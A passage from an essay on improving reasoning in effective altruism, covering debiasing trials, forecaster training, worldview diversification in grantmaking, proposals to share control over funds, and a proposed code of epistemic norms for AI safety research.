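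Scholars in other fields report similar experiences. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration but thought the results were better. They rarely gave up their original theory, and one said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Isch and colleagues had contacted 87 people, and nobody from an abandoned project replied, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Unlike the AI forecasters, these scholars could also run an experiment to see whose prediction failed.

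### Training people to reason better

Psychologists once doubted that training could reduce people's biases, but in some recent trials it has. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported results for a computer game and a video about errors such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The game reduced bias on the researchers' tests by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The video reduced it by at least 19% both times.

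A later trial used a task closer to a real decision than a test. Anne-Laure Sellier and two colleagues gave 290 graduate students similar training either before or after a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The students did not know that the case was connected to the training. Those trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, which confirmed their first hypothesis.

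In four years of tournaments on world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6–11%. If Open Philanthropy's staff improved as much, their score would fall from 0.217 to about 0.2. That is a worthwhile gain for an hour's work, but their score would still be closer to 0.25, the result of always saying 50%, than to 0, which is perfect accuracy.

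The same is true of biased estimates. If an analyst overestimates each of ten inputs by 10% and multiplies them together, the result will be about 2.6 times what it should be. If training cuts each overestimate by 30%, the result will still be about twice what it should be. None of these trials involved people who rank causes for a living, and such a trial would be difficult to run because nobody knows the right answers. But researchers could ask trained and untrained analysts to evaluate the same invented charity, using data constructed so that the right answer is known.

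### Dividing the money

Hedging is meant to limit the damage from undetected errors. Coefficient Giving calls its version *worldview diversification*, which Holden Karnofsky explained in 2016 as putting substantial resources behind each set of values and assumptions that the funder finds highly plausible, instead of backing only the one that seems best. One worldview might favour people alive today, another farmed animals and a third the long-term future. Staff compare grants within a worldview by cost-effectiveness, but no worldview can take the whole budget, even if someone claims it matters a million times more than the others.

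Splitting money between causes makes the most sense when extra money for a cause does less and less good. Suppose a funder has $100 million and is 60% confident that only cause A matters and 40% confident that only cause B does. If every million does 10 units of good in whichever cause matters, giving everything to A does 600 units on average, and an even split does 500. If instead only the first $50 million given to a cause does that much good, and every further million does 2 units, giving everything to A does 360 units on average, and the even split still does 500.

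A funder who divides money among worldviews still has to decide how much each one gets. Suppose the funder gives three worldviews $30 million each. If a colleague then points out that people who care about the present generation disagree over whether to save lives or raise incomes, the funder could count four worldviews and give each $22.5 million. People alive today would then get $45 million instead of $30 million, although nobody has learned anything new about the world. Dividing the money in proportion to the funder's confidence in each worldview would prevent this, but that confidence is a judgement, and wishful thinking can affect it as easily as it affects an estimate of a mortality rate.

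Coefficient Giving has never claimed to have a formula that avoids this. In 2018 Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of the available money for long-term causes and about 10% for straightforward charity, mainly GiveWell's recommendations. In 2026 the organisation is allocating $1 billion to those recommendations, about as much as it directed to all causes the year before. There may be good reasons for the change, such as a larger fortune to give away, but it shows that the organisation sets the shares by judgment rather than calculation.

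Hedging across worldviews protects the community from relying entirely on one mistaken argument, but not from an error that all the chosen worldviews share or from leaving out a worldview that none of the staff holds.

### Sharing power over funds

About ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better* anonymously in January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed. They argued that the community had worked hard on individuals' biases but neglected the problems of the group, which was too uniform and too dependent on a few funders. They said effective altruists welcome "shallow" criticism, such as a correction to a model, but resist "deep" criticism of leading figures or basic methods. *Doing EA Better* called for structural changes, arguing that funders' promises that critics would not suffer were not enough.

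Proposed reforms include paying known critics to write at length, giving outside experts more influence, and trying out collective decisions about grants, starting with small funds. There is at least some evidence for the failure each idea addresses. Carla Zoe Cremer's experience showed that people hold back criticism for fear of losing money, and a group that draws on more outside experts should be less likely to keep reinforcing its own opinions.

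The proposal to share control of funds met the most resistance. Nick Whitaker replied the same month in a post called *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, arguing that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz can give their fortune to whomever they like and could stop taking part if a vote went badly against their views. It is also unclear who would vote, since anyone can call themselves an effective altruist. Another reader complained that the distinction between deep and shallow criticism was never properly defined, which makes it hard to check whether the community treats the two differently.

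Voting would improve decisions only if the voters knew something that the grantmakers didn't. A thousand people who all take their ranking of causes from the same few leaders would add little, while fifty malaria specialists might add a lot. The proposals for more expertise and for broader control can therefore conflict.

Since 2023 the EA Forum has let its users vote on how to divide a donation fund worth tens of thousands of dollars. This shows that voting is practical at a small scale, but nobody has compared the results with what a professional grantmaker would have achieved with the same money.

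### Writing down the rules

A last group of reforms would change what researchers expect of one another. In 2025 Linchuan Zhang ranked methods of acquiring knowledge. Any such ranking has to rely on cases where people could check which methods worked, so it is a weaker guide to questions whose answers nobody can check.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a formal code with eight principles and a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. Safety researchers often have to show that a system will not do something dangerous, which is harder than showing what it can do. Navaie therefore wants them to look for the worst cases, state what remains uncertain and have others check their central claims.

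Navaie examined ten papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations substantially, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with such a small sample, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The contrast is still plausible, because an author can add a paragraph about limitations in an afternoon, while an independent check requires somebody else's time and money.

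Two people who used the scoring system would probably reach similar results. In a separate audit of eight papers, scorers' agreement was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But agreement about whether a paper follows a rule doesn't show that the rule makes its conclusions more accurate, and Navaie has so far only proposed a plan to test whether it does. The first laboratory to adopt the code may also look less safe than its rivals, because it would publish failed tests and remaining doubts that they don't. Navaie therefore expects that funders, journals or regulators will have to push everyone to adopt it together.
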